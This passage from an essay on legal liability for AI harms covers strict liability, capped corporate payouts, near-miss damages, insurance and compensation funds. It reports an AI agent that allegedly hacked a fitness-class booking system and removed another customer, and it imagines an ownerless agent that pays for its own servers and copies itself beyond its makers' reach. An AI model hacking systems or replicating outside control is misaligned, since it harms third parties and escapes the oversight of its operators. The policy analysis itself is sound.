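Strict liability still has to fall on someone, and an AI agent, unlike a tiger, often has no single obvious owner. Axios describes an Australian man who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A rule that always made the user pay would turn the strict tool view into law, at least for financial liability. But this user had asked for something innocent, and he could do much less than the developer to make agents safer.

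Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for those who host or deploy the model if their choices contributed to the harm. This is sensible when the developer runs the model on its own computers. It is harder to apply when anyone can download the model, change it and build an agent the developer has never seen. Rossini still saw essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially concerning model developers, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (December 2026).

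### Harms too large to pay for

A company can't pay more than it has, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. This weakens the incentive to prevent very large harms. If *W* is the most the company could pay, a company that cares only about money will take a precaution when

$$B < P \times \min(L, W)$$

where *B*, *P* and *L* are the burden, probability and loss in Learned Hand's formula. Suppose a company worth $100 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $1 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $3 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although everyone else would want it to. Strict liability doesn't change this, because the limit is the company's wealth and not the legal standard.

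Weil's answer, which he discusses in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), is to let people sue AI companies over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". A court would make the company pay for the smaller harm and also for the risk it took of a much larger one. If a near miss has probability *p* and does damage *l*, while a catastrophe has probability *q* and would do damage *C*, the company's expected payment matches the expected harm when it pays

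$$D = l + \frac{q}{p}\,C$$

after a near miss. With invented figures again, let a near miss have a 1 in 100 chance and cost $50 million, and let a $1 trillion catastrophe have a 1 in 100,000 chance. The company would owe $50 million for the damage and $1 billion for the risk. The threat of that payment gives it a reason to prevent the catastrophe while there is still a company to pay.

The method is hard to apply because nobody knows *q*. If the catastrophe were a hundred times more likely, the extra payment would be $100 billion, which few companies could afford. The method also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself. And it would charge a company a huge sum for a disaster that didn't happen, even though the company may have done nothing blameworthy. One can defend the payment as a price for risking other people's lives, but calling it a punishment would be misleading.

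A commentary from the legal research group LawAI accepts that existing law doesn't deter very large harms well enough, but argues that liability law could. It argues that liability is a suitable way to influence developers because many harms from AI will probably be fairly easy to trace to particular systems and companies. Compulsory insurance would also help, since an insurer that had to cover $50 billion of damage would want to inspect a developer's safety work before setting a price, though few insurers would cover $1 trillion.

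A compensation fund could pay victims even if the company were bankrupt. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares such no-fault schemes with ordinary liability and with immunity for companies that accept outside audits. The United States already has a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries, which it finances with a small tax on each dose. An AI fund financed the same way would compensate people quickly, but it would do little to encourage care unless riskier developers paid more.

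A fund could also help when there is nobody to sue. Farrar (2026) reports in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed classifying AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals, by how dangerous they are and whether someone is responsible for them. A city's chatbot that gives bad advice is like a Pomeranian because it poses little risk and has a clear owner. A system that controls vehicles is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Dangerous systems that nobody owns or controls are like wolves, which the medieval English tried to exterminate.

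Farrar calls the Hugging Face break-in a version of the wolf problem, but it seems more like a pit bull that got off its lead, since OpenAI was easy to identify once the two companies compared their records. A real wolf would be an agent that paid for its own servers and copied itself between them long after its makers had lost track of it. A court might seize the agent's funds, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, but those would cover only a small part of the damage from a large disaster.

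Money is also a poor remedy when many people have died. The threat of lawsuits can prevent deaths only if companies expect to survive and pay, so the White House's preference for lawsuits over rules is least convincing for the largest risks. Requirements to test a model or build safeguards before release don't depend on how much the developer could pay afterwards.
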